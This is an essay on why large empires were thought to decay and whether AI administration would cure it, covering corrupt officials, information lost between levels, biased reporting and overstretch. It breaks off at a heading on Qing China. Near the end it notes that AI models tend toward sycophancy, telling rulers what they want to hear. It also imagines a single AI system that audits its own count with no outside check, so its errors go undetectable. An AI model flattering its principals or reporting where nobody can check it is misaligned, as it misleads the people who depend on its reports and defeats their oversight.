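# Principal-Agent and Information Failures in Large Empires, and Whether AI Administration Removes Them

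## Why large states were thought to decay

The rulers of large empires governed through officials they could not watch. A governor several weeks' ride from the capital collected the taxes, judged the lawsuits and wrote the reports, and the ruler knew little about the province beyond what those reports contained. Political writers long held that such states decay because of their size. Immanuel Kant wrote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, until a "soulless despotism" has uprooted whatever good was growing and collapses into anarchy. The claim has practical importance again because AI systems can now do part of an official's work. If empires decayed because officials were unreliable and information was bad, a state that governed through machines might escape the decay, or it might replace familiar failures with errors that nobody can find.

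### What Kant claimed and what he left out

Kant's passage, which scholars cite as 8:367 after its volume and page in the standard German edition, is part of an argument about peace. He compares a world of many neighboring states with one in which a single power has overgrown the rest and become a "universal monarchy". He regards the first as a condition of war unless a federation restrains the states, but he prefers it because he thinks law weakens over distance.

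Kant claims that in a large state law weakens, despotism follows, and despotism ends in anarchy, but he explains none of these steps. In an earlier essay, *On the Common Saying*, he says that overgrown states have fallen into the worst despotism more than once, but he names no case. A footnote in M. Campbell Smith's translation (available on Project Gutenberg) quotes his later remark that a union of states can become too large to govern, and so to protect its members. This restates the claim without explaining it. A law has the same wording at the frontier as in the capital, so something must weaken it along the way, and Kant does not say what.

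Some readers doubt that Kant objected to size itself. Pauline Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that Kant objects to an empire that takes over other states, and that he continued to defend a voluntary world federation as an ideal. On her reading, he did not mean that a union of states is more likely to be despotic than its members. Bo Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, answers that despotism depends on how a ruler governs now, whatever the state's origin; Kant himself conceded that civil societies usually began in violence. The wording favors Fang, since the clause that gives Kant's reason mentions extent but not conquest.

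Fang's own explanation is political. In a very large state, most people stop following public affairs because these are so remote from their lives, and a ruler without foreign rivals loses a strong reason to leave his subjects the freedom that trade needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* similarly labels Kant's objection the "tyranny argument". Fang sets ineffective administration aside in one sentence, saying that Kant's worry about it came from limited historical experience and that technology can solve it. He offers no argument that technology can do this, which a proposal for AI administration would have to establish. He also warns that rulers have more motive than their subjects to adopt new technology. A perfectly administered empire could therefore still be the despotism that Kant feared.

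Kant also thought a monarchy could reform itself more easily than a democracy in which the people both make and execute the laws. According to Fang, this is because a single ruler cannot govern alone and has to publish rules to direct the people he acts through. These rules give his private will a fixed public form, which later reformers can improve. Delegation was therefore a source of law for Kant, whatever other problems it caused. A ruler served only by machines would still need to write instructions, but he would not need to publish them.

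### The older version

Montesquieu explained in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) how distance weakens a government. He thought a republic needs a small territory because in a large one some offices carry more power than anyone can safely give to a single citizen, and private interests crowd out a public good that few people can see. A monarchy can be of moderate size, but if it grows larger, great nobles living on estates far from the prince may drop their allegiance because they have nothing to fear from a slow and distant government. He concluded that a large empire needs a despot, who can make quick decisions to offset the distance that orders travel, use fear to keep remote governors at work, and change the law constantly because unexpected events multiply as territory grows.

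Montesquieu treats despotism as a remedy for distance, whereas Kant treats it as a stage in a large state's decay. Their views are still close, because Montesquieu also held that despotic government is corrupt by nature and lasts only where climate, religion or circumstance imposes some order on it. His evidence is weak, since he attributes Asia's empires to wide plains and a "servile spirit" without testing that explanation. The two mechanisms he describes, slow messages and unwatched governors, still hold up. He also quotes a Chinese author who blamed the fall of two dynasties, "Tsin and Soüi" (the Qin and the Sui), on princes who gave up general supervision and tried to govern everything themselves. That diagnosis challenges the view that doing without officials would solve the problem of bad ones.

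Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *On Social Contract* (1762), described several mechanisms of decay in one chapter. Each layer of government, from the city up through the district and the province to the viceroy, costs the people more than the one below it, until hardly anything remains for emergencies. Uniform laws do not suit provinces with different customs and climates, while different laws confuse people who mix and intermarry. The leaders have too much business and "see nothing for themselves", so clerks run the state. Distant officials try to evade or exploit the central authority, and upholding it against them uses up the public's energy. Rousseau treats all this as one process, in which the state is crushed by its own weight. But the mechanisms need to be considered separately when judging a remedy, since one that stops officials from cheating may do nothing about unsuitable laws.

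### Four causes

Economists treat self-serving officials as a case of the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, and the problem is the loss that arises when the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent knows or does. Both conditions are necessary, because a greedy governor can do little harm under constant observation, and a governor who wants what the ruler wants has no reason to cheat even when unobserved. Montesquieu, drawing on the Roman historian Livy, gives the example of Carthage, where Hannibal returned to find that the magistrates and leading citizens had been turning public revenue into private income.

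Information can also be lost when everyone is honest. A clerk who condenses ten reports into one has to leave something out, the next clerk leaves out more, and orders lose detail in the same way as they travel down. Control loss is the part of a report's content, or of an instruction's intent, that disappears between the levels of a hierarchy. Self-serving officials add to it by falsifying reports. Better pay or harsher punishment may change what an official wants, but neither will make a summary complete. The Qin and Sui princes may be an example, if Montesquieu's Chinese author was right that they tried to decide everything themselves, since they could act only on the information that reached them.

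In other cases, nobody can report a province's affairs to the center because the center has no register or common unit of measure for recording them, and the people who understand those affairs carry the knowledge in their heads. The political scientist James C. Scott calls the missing quality "legibility", the extent to which a society exists in standard records that a central state can read and act on. Spain's colonial government in the Philippines had this problem with surnames, so in 1849 the governor ordered families to take theirs from a printed catalogue.

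Overstretch occurs when a state's commitments, above all military ones, exceed the resources it can raise to meet them. It can happen without dishonesty or ignorance, since a ruler can know the exact shortfall and still be unable to withdraw. Kant did have a theory of overstretch. He argued that despotic rulers go to war lightly because their subjects bear the burdens, and Kleingeld notes that he thought such burdens had brought down the old French monarchy. Kant also thought war debt made the problem worse, because it grows unnoticed as long as the creditors do not all want their money at once.

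### Legibility in both directions

*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Scott, 2010) begins with names. Local people identify persons, households and places precisely enough for their own needs, but the names they use may mean little to anyone else. A state needs names that let an official "stranger" pick out one person or place without doubt and that work in many localities at once, so it simplifies. The editors of Cato Unbound, the online journal that published the essay, write more generally that a state has to codify and regularize local practice before it can exercise power over a large population. They add that legibility, in the sense of being able to know what is really going on among the governed, is scarce and involves trade-offs.

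The economist J. Bradford DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), points out that a state that knows too little about its society cannot help people against roving bandits or local notables. A state that knows enough to help can still commit ideological terror or simply blunder, and neither kind of state has been very good at restraining its own officials. Knowing about the population is different from knowing about the officials who govern it, though reformers easily confuse the two. The center could have a perfect register of households and still learn nothing from it about its tax collectors.

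Too much simplification does damage in a different way. In Scott's best-known case, states that saw a forest as timber missed the food, medicine, clothing and shelter that people got from it. The omission does harm only when the state manages the forest by its ledger and so removes what the ledger left out. Jacob Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, stresses that Scott's planners actively reshape a complicated society, sometimes breaking it, until they can know it, and that they often learn much of what they need to administer it.

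Levy contrasts this with the view of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who he thinks took the planner's own agency less seriously. Once a state has remade a society to match its records, an auditor who compares the two will find no discrepancy. But standard records leave out local knowledge, the practical understanding of particular places and people. When the state's changes destroy that knowledge, people lose the best means of noticing what else was destroyed.

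### Which use of AI, and which kind of error

People who propose AI as a cure for these failures may have different arrangements in mind. AI may monitor officials who still make the decisions, for example by checking attendance photographs or comparing a road contractor's claims with satellite images. It may advise officials by ranking files or drafting decisions for them to sign. In the third arrangement, the only one that is AI administration in the full sense, AI may gather the reports, make the decision, and carry it out with no official in between.

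Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the next. If cameras get absent teachers back into their classrooms, that shows that observation changes what people do, but not whether a machine could teach. With advice, the result depends on the official as much as on the software, because he may catch its mistakes, ignore it, or sign without reading. A good record in an advisory role may therefore be due in large part to the officials whom full automation would replace, and a bad record may be their fault, so neither shows how the software would perform without them.

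An undetected error is one that nobody has found yet, though some available check would reveal it. If a governor reports that an empty granary is full, an inspector can find the error by looking inside. An undetectable error is one that nobody outside the system has an independent way to recognize. Suppose that a single AI system counts the grain, keeps the register, answers complaints and audits the count, and that the state has closed the granary to visitors and pensioned off everyone who knew the district's harvests. If the system then reported the same empty granary as full, nobody outside it could discover the error.

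Whether an error is undetectable thus depends on its surroundings as well as on the error itself. A state can make undetected errors undetectable by dismissing the people who would have noticed them, and it can make some of them detectable again by paying for an independent source. Some errors fall in between, because a famine or revolt can expose them, but only late and after great harm.

Replacing officials with AI systems could remove each of the four causes, reduce it, move it elsewhere or leave it untouched. A cause is removed if the condition behind the loss no longer exists, for instance because the agent has no aims apart from its principal's. It is reduced if the condition persists but causes less loss. It has moved if the loss turns up somewhere else, perhaps at the company that trains the AI system that replaces the governor, or in a mistake that every district now shares. Such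 a move matters most when it takes the loss from a place where someone could detect it to a place where nobody can. Overstretch would be untouched if the ruler already knew that the empire could not pay for its wars and fought them anyway.

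## Models of distant officials and reports passed upward

Economists have modeled most of these failures, though not overstretch. The models are crude, but each isolates a few quantities, such as the chance of catching a corrupt official, and shows how much the loss depends on them. This helps in judging a new technology, because one can ask which of these quantities it would change.

A failure can start with the agent, the channel or the principal. In an agent failure, the official's own interests cause the loss, so a successor with no private stake in the province would do better. In a channel failure, the ruler loses control even when he and the official want the same thing. In a principal failure, the ruler's rewards and threats cause the false report or bad decision, so a new official under the same incentives would behave in much the same way.

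### Bribes, detection and pay

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to keep people such as policemen and auditors honest when offenders can bribe them. One answer is to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere. The excess, added up over the rest of a career, is the rent that an official loses if the ruler dismisses him. An official who takes a bribe gains the bribe and risks the rent, so he stays honest as long as

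probability of detection × rent lost on dismissal ≥ bribe.

Suppose the bribe is 100. If the ruler catches one corrupt official in twenty, the rent has to be at least 2,000. If he catches half of them, 200 is enough.

These figures assume that a dismissed official keeps the bribe. In *Corruption Lecture 2*, Olken assumes that he forfeits it. The official's wage w must then equal his expected income from corruption, which is the outside wage v if he is caught, with probability p, and his wage plus the bribe b if he is not. Solving w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w) gives a premium w − v of b(1 − p)/p, or 1,900 at 5% detection and 100 at 50%. The assumption hardly matters when detection is rare, which is the relevant case for a distant province.

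A ruler could also deter misconduct with severe punishment instead of higher pay. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites a 1974 result by the economist James Mirrlees, that a "burn them in oil" solution arises naturally in certain principal-agent models. A severe enough penalty deters people even if the ruler seldom applies it, and threatening officials costs less than raising their salaries. Few emperors faced the constitutional limits on punishment that modern governments do.

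But this argument holds only if the ruler never punishes the innocent. If he also dismisses honest officials with probability q, honesty protects them less, and the condition becomes (p − q) × rent ≥ bribe. With 5% detection and 3% false accusation, the required rent rises from 2,000 to 5,000. A new monitoring system that caught half the corrupt officials but also accused 40% of the honest ones would still require a rent of 1,000, five times the 200 needed if it accused no honest officials.

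Human inspectors add a further cost because they can take bribes too. An inspector who catches a governor with a rent of 2,000 can ask for nearly that much to keep quiet. If the ruler has only a 5% chance of catching the inspector, the inspector's own rent has to be about 40,000. If the chance of detection is 50% for both men, the governor needs a rent of 200 and the inspector 400. Better detection therefore saves more than the simple formula implies, provided it also works on the inspectors.

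The ruler may also find it hard to tell how well he detects misconduct. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* points out that different intensities of monitoring can produce the same number of detections. For example, if 1,000 officials take bribes and inspectors catch 5% of them, the ruler learns of 50 cases. He also learns of 50 if only 100 officials take bribes and inspectors catch half, so he cannot infer from the count alone how common bribery is or how effective his inspectors are.

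So better technology could change the probability of detection, the rate of false accusation, or both. Field evidence supports the basic mechanism. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) reviewed the microeconomic studies and found robust evidence that corruption responds to incentives, but also that the effects of anti-corruption policies often fade as officials find other ways to enrich themselves. An official who is likely to be caught at one kind of theft can switch to another. Tuan-Hwee Sng, and separately Debin Ma and Jared Rubin, have modeled the same problem of pay and monitoring among imperial China's tax officials.

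### Loss between levels

In the next model, reports become inaccurate even when nobody lies. Gordon Tullock, an economist who wrote about bureaucracy in the 1960s, compared communication inside a government office to a children's whispering game. Econlib quotes his claim that the amount of error "would increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

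*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) gives a formula for how control weakens as orders pass down a hierarchy. It defines control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If that fraction is *a* at each step and there are *n* levels, the fraction of the ruler's intentions satisfied at the bottom is *a* to the power *n* − 1. The number of levels depends on the span of control, which is the number of subordinates each manager supervises. Six steps separate the ruler from a million staff at the bottom if the span is 10, but only three if it is 100.

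If 90% of the ruler's intent survives each step, 73% survives three steps and 53% survives six. If a report must travel up the same chain before the ruler can issue an order, and loses content at the same rate, 53% survives the round trip in the three-step hierarchy and 28% in the six-step one.

Williamson insisted that this loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' objectives, though it is worse when they do not. It is therefore a channel failure. He cited experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reproduces the passage in which Williamson describes the results. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen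 people had redrawn it in turn. Bartlett's subjects, who could compare their own version only with the one before it, were often quite satisfied that they had left out only unessential matters.

The gain from a wider span may be smaller than the difference between 53% and 73%. A manager with 100 subordinates has less time for each of them than a manager with ten, so more information is probably lost at each step. If the share that survives a step falls from 90% to 81%, the flatter hierarchy does no better than the taller one, since 0.81 cubed is also 53%. Williamson also noted that a chief executive who is already fully occupied can learn about new parts of the organization only by giving up detail about the old ones. This limit would hold even if every message arrived intact.

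Other economists have disputed the model. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that the limit on size depends on how supervision works, and that it disappears if employees cannot tell when they are being watched. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that effective monitoring can correct errors along the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, the second because a copy cannot be more faithful to the original than the copy it was made from. This holds when each person in the chain sees only the previous version, but not when the ruler has another route to the original, such as an inspector who reads the village register and reports straight to the palace.

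Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also make the stronger claim that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. They base this on a simulation of an organization in which the quality of communication changes over time. An organization is uncontrollable, in their sense, when control has fallen so low that the superior lacks the information to diagnose what is wrong, and so cannot repair it. The simulation shows that such a collapse is plausible under their equation, but not how often or how soon real organizations collapse. It also illustrates how a ruler can lose the ability to find an error he could once have found.

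Technology could change both the span of control and the share of information that survives each step. Copying a digital record does not alter it, and a minister who can open a village's own register skips all six reporting steps. But no ruler can read a million registers, so some person or program still has to summarize them and decide what he sees.

### Reports from an official with a stake

Now suppose that reports reach the ruler intact, but the official wants something slightly different from what the ruler wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who has to act on the sender's message. In the model, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

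A governor reporting a food shortage to his ruler can illustrate the uniform-quadratic case, the standard example in economic models of biased reporting. The shortage is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the governor observes it. The ruler wants to send relief that exactly matches the shortage, while the governor wants a little more, by an amount b called his bias. Each man's loss is the square of the difference between the relief sent and the relief he wanted.

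Governors will not keep reporting exact shortages honestly here. If the ruler believed every figure, a governor with a shortage of 0.40 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.45 and get what he wanted. The ruler knows this, so he would subtract 0.05, and the governor would then add more. Governors can still report honestly in broad grades, because overstating a shortage by a whole grade may bring far more relief than they want.

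The number of grades follows from the governor who sits exactly on the boundary between two of them. When the ruler hears a grade, he sends relief for the middle of its range. The boundary governor must find the relief for the lower grade and for the higher grade equally good, so his preferred amount has to lie halfway between them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, shows that this forces each range to be wider than the one below it by 4b. With N grades, the extra widths add up to 4b(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)), which equals 2N(N − 1)b. All the ranges have to fit between 0 and 1 and the lowest must have some width, so

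2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For a bias of 0.05, three grades give 0.6, which fits, and four give 1.2, which does not. The most informative system of reports then looks like this:

| Report | Shortages it covers | Relief the ruler sends |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The word "severe" covers more than half of all possible shortages, so the ruler cannot tell a poor year from a famine. Reports are vaguest in the direction the governor wants to exaggerate. In *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) works through the opposite case, where the sender wants less than the receiver does, and gets the same limit but with the widest range at the bottom. A governor who wants low taxes would be in that position when he reports the harvest.

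A faster telegraph line does not help with this problem. In the model, messages are already free and arrive exactly as sent, and the governor can make his figure as precise as he likes. The formula includes the bias and the number of grades, but not speed or capacity. The ruler cannot believe a precise figure, and sending it by telegraph does not make it more believable. A smaller bias does help. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the governor can tell the ruler nothing, but at 0.01 he can use seven grades, and at 0.001 he can use 22.

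Removing noise from the line may even make reports less informative. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows this for a bias of 0.1, where a perfect line allows two grades of report, divided at 0.3. If one message in 126 arrives garbled, three grades become possible, and the ruler's expected loss falls by about 3%. A ruler who knows that a low report may be an error sends slightly more relief than the report calls for, so the governor has less reason to exaggerate. The benefit is small and requires the ruler and governor to settle on a particular way of using the messages, so the result has little use as policy, but it shows that a cleaner line does not remedy an agent failure.

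A ruler might do better to let a better-informed governor decide than to ask him for reports. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared these two arrangements and found that a principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to his own uncertainty. In the example above, a governor who decides for himself always sends 0.05 too much, so the ruler's loss is 0.0025 (0.05 squared). If the ruler decides in the capital from three grades of report, his average loss is about 0.016, more than six times as much. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off. A communication system could therefore do harm if it leads a ruler to take decisions back from governors he still depends on for the facts.

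An AI system in the governor's place would reduce the bias, which is the quantity worth changing, if its aims were closer to the ruler's than the governor's were. Technology could also let the ruler check reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Crawford and Sobel model with older work in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A satellite photograph of the fields moves a governor closer to being unable to lie, because it makes a false report riskier.

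A second informant can help in a similar way. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which, whenever two informants' reports disagree, the ruler takes an action that both dislike, so neither gains by lying alone. He warns that the assumption behind the simplest version may be unrealistic. The arrangement would also fail if the informants could agree on a lie. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which adding informants or improving outside information leads the informants to reveal less and leaves the person they report to worse off.

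### Work that nobody measures

Officials do several jobs at once, and a ruler can usually measure only some of them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991 with a model in which an agent divides his effort between tasks and the principal can reward only observable results. A stronger reward for a measured task makes the agent work harder at it, but it also means he gives up more reward when he spends time on anything else.

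A hypothetical magistrate on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week collecting taxes and 20 maintaining dikes. The capital can count the taxes but cannot see the dikes. Because taxes depend on fields that have not flooded, we can assume that the value of his work to the state is the product of the hours he spends on each task, which is 20 × 20, or 400. If the ruler offers a bonus on taxes and the magistrate moves ten hours from dikes to taxes, his tax work rises by half, but the value of his work falls to 30 × 10, or 300. If he has no preference between the tasks, even a tiny bonus is enough to make him spend all 40 hours on taxes, since only tax work earns the bonus. The capital would then record twice the original effort on taxes, while the value of his work would fall to 40 × 0, or zero.

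The capital's figures improve throughout this decline, at least until a dike breaks. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even when the principal can measure one task perfectly. They also suggested giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another.

The magistrate in this example neglects the dikes because of how the ruler pays him, not because he is corrupt or biased, and his successor would neglect them too. The neglect is therefore a principal failure, although rulers usually cause it while trying to fix an agent failure, namely officials not working hard enough.

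The effect of better technology depends on whether it measures new things or the same things more accurately. Sensors on the dikes would remove the problem in the example. A more precise count of the taxes would make it worse if the ruler responded by raising the bonus. An AI system might have time for every task. But someone would still have to specify its goals and judge it by recorded results, and unrecorded work would be as easy to neglect as before. Scott's forest managers had the same difficulty with what their timber ledgers omitted.

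### Officials who echo the ruler

A ruler can also corrupt reports through the way he judges the people who make them. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) describes a mild form of this in an ordinary firm. A manager wants a worker to investigate something but has no objective way to check the result, so he compares the worker's report with his own impression and rewards agreement. The worker has some idea of what the manager thinks and shades the report toward it.

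Suppose a ruler's hunches about whether a harvest has failed are right 60% of the time, a governor's investigations are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The ruler rewards the governor only when his report matches the hunch. If the governor reports honestly, he agrees with the ruler in 56% of cases and loses the reward in the other 44%. If he knows the hunch and repeats it, he always gets the reward, but his reports are right only 60% of the time. A ruler who mistook the repeated hunch for an independent finding would think himself 86% likely to be right.

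If the ruler stopped rewarding the governor for agreeing with him, the governor would have no reason to lie, but he would also have no reason to investigate. Prendergast's manager faces the same choice between honest reports and hard work, as long as he can check the reports only against his own opinion.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma: the more a ruler can punish disloyalty, the more reason people have to pretend to be loyal, and the less he knows about who supports him. If 70 of 100 officials are loyal, and 20 of the other 30 are willing to admit they are not, the ruler hears professions of loyalty from 80 people, of whom about 88% are sincere. If he frightens those 20 into pretending too, he hears the same professions from all 100, of whom only 70% are sincere.

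Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have modeled how such a situation can reinforce itself and leave even a rational dictator badly informed. In their model, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he falls later. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty than on competence when he chooses subordinates, and less competent subordinates make a wrong policy more likely.

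A ruler with more to lose from betrayal may choose a loyal adviser over a more competent one, as an example with invented numbers shows. The competent adviser gives bad advice 10% of the time and has a 10% chance of betraying the ruler, while the loyal one gives bad advice 40% of the time and has a 2% chance of betraying him. Bad advice does the ruler 10 units of harm. If losing power would do him 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 3 from the competent adviser and 4.4 from the loyal one, so he picks the competent one. After years of repression, losing power might do him 100 units of harm. The expected harm is then 11 from the competent adviser and 6 from the loyal one, so he switches, and the chance of bad advice rises from 10% to 40%.

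Surveillance could reverse the switch. If it cut the competent adviser's chance of betrayal to 3%, the expected loss from employing him would fall to 4, and the ruler could employ him again. But surveillance also makes repression easier, and if more repression raised the harm from losing power above 300, the ruler would go back to the loyal adviser. The model does not show which effect is larger.

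Replacing the adviser with an AI system might remove the risk of betrayal, and with it the ruler's reason to choose loyalty over competence. But the ruler could still retrain or discard a system that contradicted him. He could easily find one that agreed with him, because AI models tend to tell users what they appear to want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. An AI system would report more honestly than a frightened governor only if the ruler kept it after it told him he was wrong, or if someone he could not overrule kept it in place.

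## Statistical studies of empires: lifespan, size, overstretch and distance

The models show how dishonest officials, messages that lose information and a ruler's own incentives could weaken a large state, but not whether large states actually weaken. Kant and Montesquieu assumed they do. Historians' dates for the start and end of empires allow a rough test. If empires decay, an old one should be more likely to end in the coming year than a young one.

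### Whether empires grow weaker with age

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age. He used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s for 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans fit an exponential distribution, the pattern that appears when the risk of ending is the same every year.

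Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from the last five thousand years. In an exponential distribution, the chance that an empire lasts at least *t* years is

e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the average lifespan. Ciliberti's average was 298 years, compared with about 220 in Arbesman's sample. The risk of ending is then about 1 in 300 each year, and an empire of any age has a 71% chance of surviving another century. The rest of the data agree with the curve. It predicts a median lifespan of 207 years, and the actual median was 210. A standard test of fit gave a p-value of 0.71, so the data give no reason to reject the curve, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove it right. He took the average from the same data he was testing, which makes the test too lenient, but a stricter version would not reject the curve either.

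Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They used survival analysis to estimate a state's risk of ending at each age, given that it had lasted that long. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the pattern appeared in both databases they used, one with 324 states and the other with 291 polities.

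The disagreement probably comes partly from what each researcher counted. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the larger of the two databases, which includes only states whose institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. This rule leaves out kingdoms that fell apart when their founders died, so it lowers the apparent risk for young states. Ciliberti's list has no such rule and includes Queen Zenobia's kingdom of Palmyra, which lasted only a few years. Kemp also left out two of the five longest-lived polities on Ciliberti's list, Elam and the Venetian Empire, because their statehood or dates were in doubt. Leaving out very short and very long lives makes a constant risk look like a rising one, but it is unclear whether this effect could explain the whole rise.

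Differences between states can hide aging as well. Suppose half of all states are frail, with a 1% risk of ending each year, and the other half are sturdy, with a 0.2% risk. The average risk starts at 0.6%. After a century most of the frail states have ended, so the average among the survivors is about 0.45%, though no state has become safer. If the overall risk stays constant instead of falling, individual states may therefore be getting weaker. The same process might explain why the risk in Scheffer and colleagues' data levels off after two centuries.

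Arbesman's 41 empires are also too few to rule out a moderate rise in risk with age, and Kemp points out that they do not include every empire of the period. On balance, Scheffer and colleagues have the better evidence, because they had more cases and estimated the risk at each age directly. But they found no further increase after a state's second century. A state slowly collapsing under its own weight, as Rousseau described, should have kept growing more fragile in its third and fourth centuries.

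None of these researchers measured the quality of administration, and many of the endings they counted were not collapses. Kemp's database records an ending when a Chinese general or rebel founded a new dynasty, and also when the Roman Republic became an empire. The new rulers often kept the old offices. China's central bureaucracy outlived many dynasties, so the average life of a dynasty is better evidence of how long a family could hold the throne than of how long officials could run the country.

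Scheffer and colleagues suggest investigating several reasons why states might become less resilient, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich an elite at everyone else's expense. A theory that institutions rot with age, such as the economist Robin Hanson's, fits a rising risk better than a constant one, but so does an explanation based on exhausted soils. Resilience describes one case in which archaeologists can follow the weakening directly. The Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the southwestern United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time.

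### Shocks that no administration controls

Some empires end because of events no official caused. *The vulnerability of aging states* lists conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts as the obvious immediate causes. Of these, only coups are plainly failures to control officials. Better government can help a state resist conquest, but it cannot stop a stronger neighbor from appearing.

Ciliberti goes further and argues that the most likely cause of a large empire's collapse is a sudden, rare shock from outside, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. He measured each empire's size over its life by the number of modern countries it covered. On average, empires grew for the first 80% of their lives and were still about as large as their historical average when they ended. Those that lasted less than three centuries did not shrink before they ended.

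The inference is weak because an empire can decay without losing territory. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, expanded into Tibet and Central Asia in the eighteenth century, but its tax revenue began to fall in the same century.

Outside shocks still limit what better administration could achieve. If half of Ciliberti's annual risk of 1 in 300 came from events beyond anyone's control, a state with no administrative failures would last about 600 years on average instead of 300. But the two kinds of risk are hard to separate. The archaeologist Timothy Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and catastrophes are often only triggers, whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society. A drought does less harm where officials have kept the granaries full. The added lifespan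 from better administration therefore depends on how many disasters an empire could have survived with honest and well-informed officials, which cannot be estimated from lifespans alone.

### One center and several frontiers

The best-known account of overstretch is the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). Kennedy argued that a leading power takes on commitments while its economy is large compared with its rivals'. When the rivals grow faster, it still has the commitments but a smaller share of the world's resources. It then spends more on its armed forces and invests less, which slows its growth further. Kennedy traced this sequence through Habsburg Spain and Britain and warned that the United States might follow.

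Critics objected mainly to the warning. The political scientist Samuel Huntington replied that high consumption threatened American growth more than military spending did. Joseph Nye, also a political scientist, argued that people exaggerated American decline by comparing the present with the years just after 1945, when the war had left every rival in ruins. The Soviet Union, which had spent a much larger share of its income on its military than the United States, broke up in 1991. Its breakup supports Kennedy's mechanism better than it supports his warning. But a handful of great powers, chosen because they declined, cannot show how often overstretch brings a state down.

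In Ko, Koyama and Sng's model (*Unified China and Divided Europe*, 2018), whether a single center can defend a large territory depends on the direction of the threats as well as their strength. A severe threat from one side favors a single large state, because small states cannot raise enough revenue to resist it. Threats from several sides favor several states, each defending its own frontier.

In an invented example, ten provinces lie in a row from north to south, and each can raise 10 units of revenue. If the only enemy is in the north and holding that enemy off takes 60 units, a state with five provinces has only 50 and falls. A united state has 100 and survives, especially if its capital is near the northern frontier. If instead there is an enemy at each end and holding off each one takes 30 units, two states of five provinces can do this with 20 units each to spare. A united state with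 its capital in the middle has to send forces across five provinces in both directions. If they lose a tenth of their strength in each province, the state has to spend about 51 units on each frontier, or 102 in total, which is more than it can raise.

Size alone cannot explain why large states hold together or break up. China proper, the farming region south of the Great Wall, covers 2.8 million square kilometers, and western Europe slightly more than 2.5 million. Yet a single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800, while Europe had 114 independent states by 1300. China's main threat came from the north, where nomads from the Eurasian steppe raided settled farmland, whereas Europe faced invasions from Scandinavia, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. The Chinese could defeat the nomads but not conquer them, because the nomads had no cities to lose and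 could retreat across the grassland with their herds.

Ko and colleagues also tested the model against China's history. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability that China was unified. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade, so the attacks account for roughly 16 to 21 points. Other researchers have found that cold and drought on the steppe often drove the attacks, which makes it less likely that the association arose because unified dynasties provoked them. The statistics therefore support the claim that a threat from the steppe encouraged unification, but they do not test the proposed reason, that small states could not afford to defend themselves. The explanation of Europe's divisions rests on a narrative of Rome and its would-be successors, and Ko and colleagues accept that culture,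 institutions and terrain mattered too.

A united China avoided wasteful rivalry between states, taxed lightly and grew faster in peacetime, but when the central government failed, the whole country suffered. Before 1750, China had five wars that killed more than five million people, according to rough estimates, and Europe had two. Europeans paid higher taxes to support many governments, but a disaster that destroyed one state left others standing.

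Better information would only partly help an overstretched ruler. In the example, faster communication might let his armies waste less strength on the way to the frontier, which could save a state that was short by two units but would not save one that was short by fifty. He could also try to raise more revenue from the same provinces, but he would depend on his tax collectors to do it.

### Distance and light taxes in Qing China

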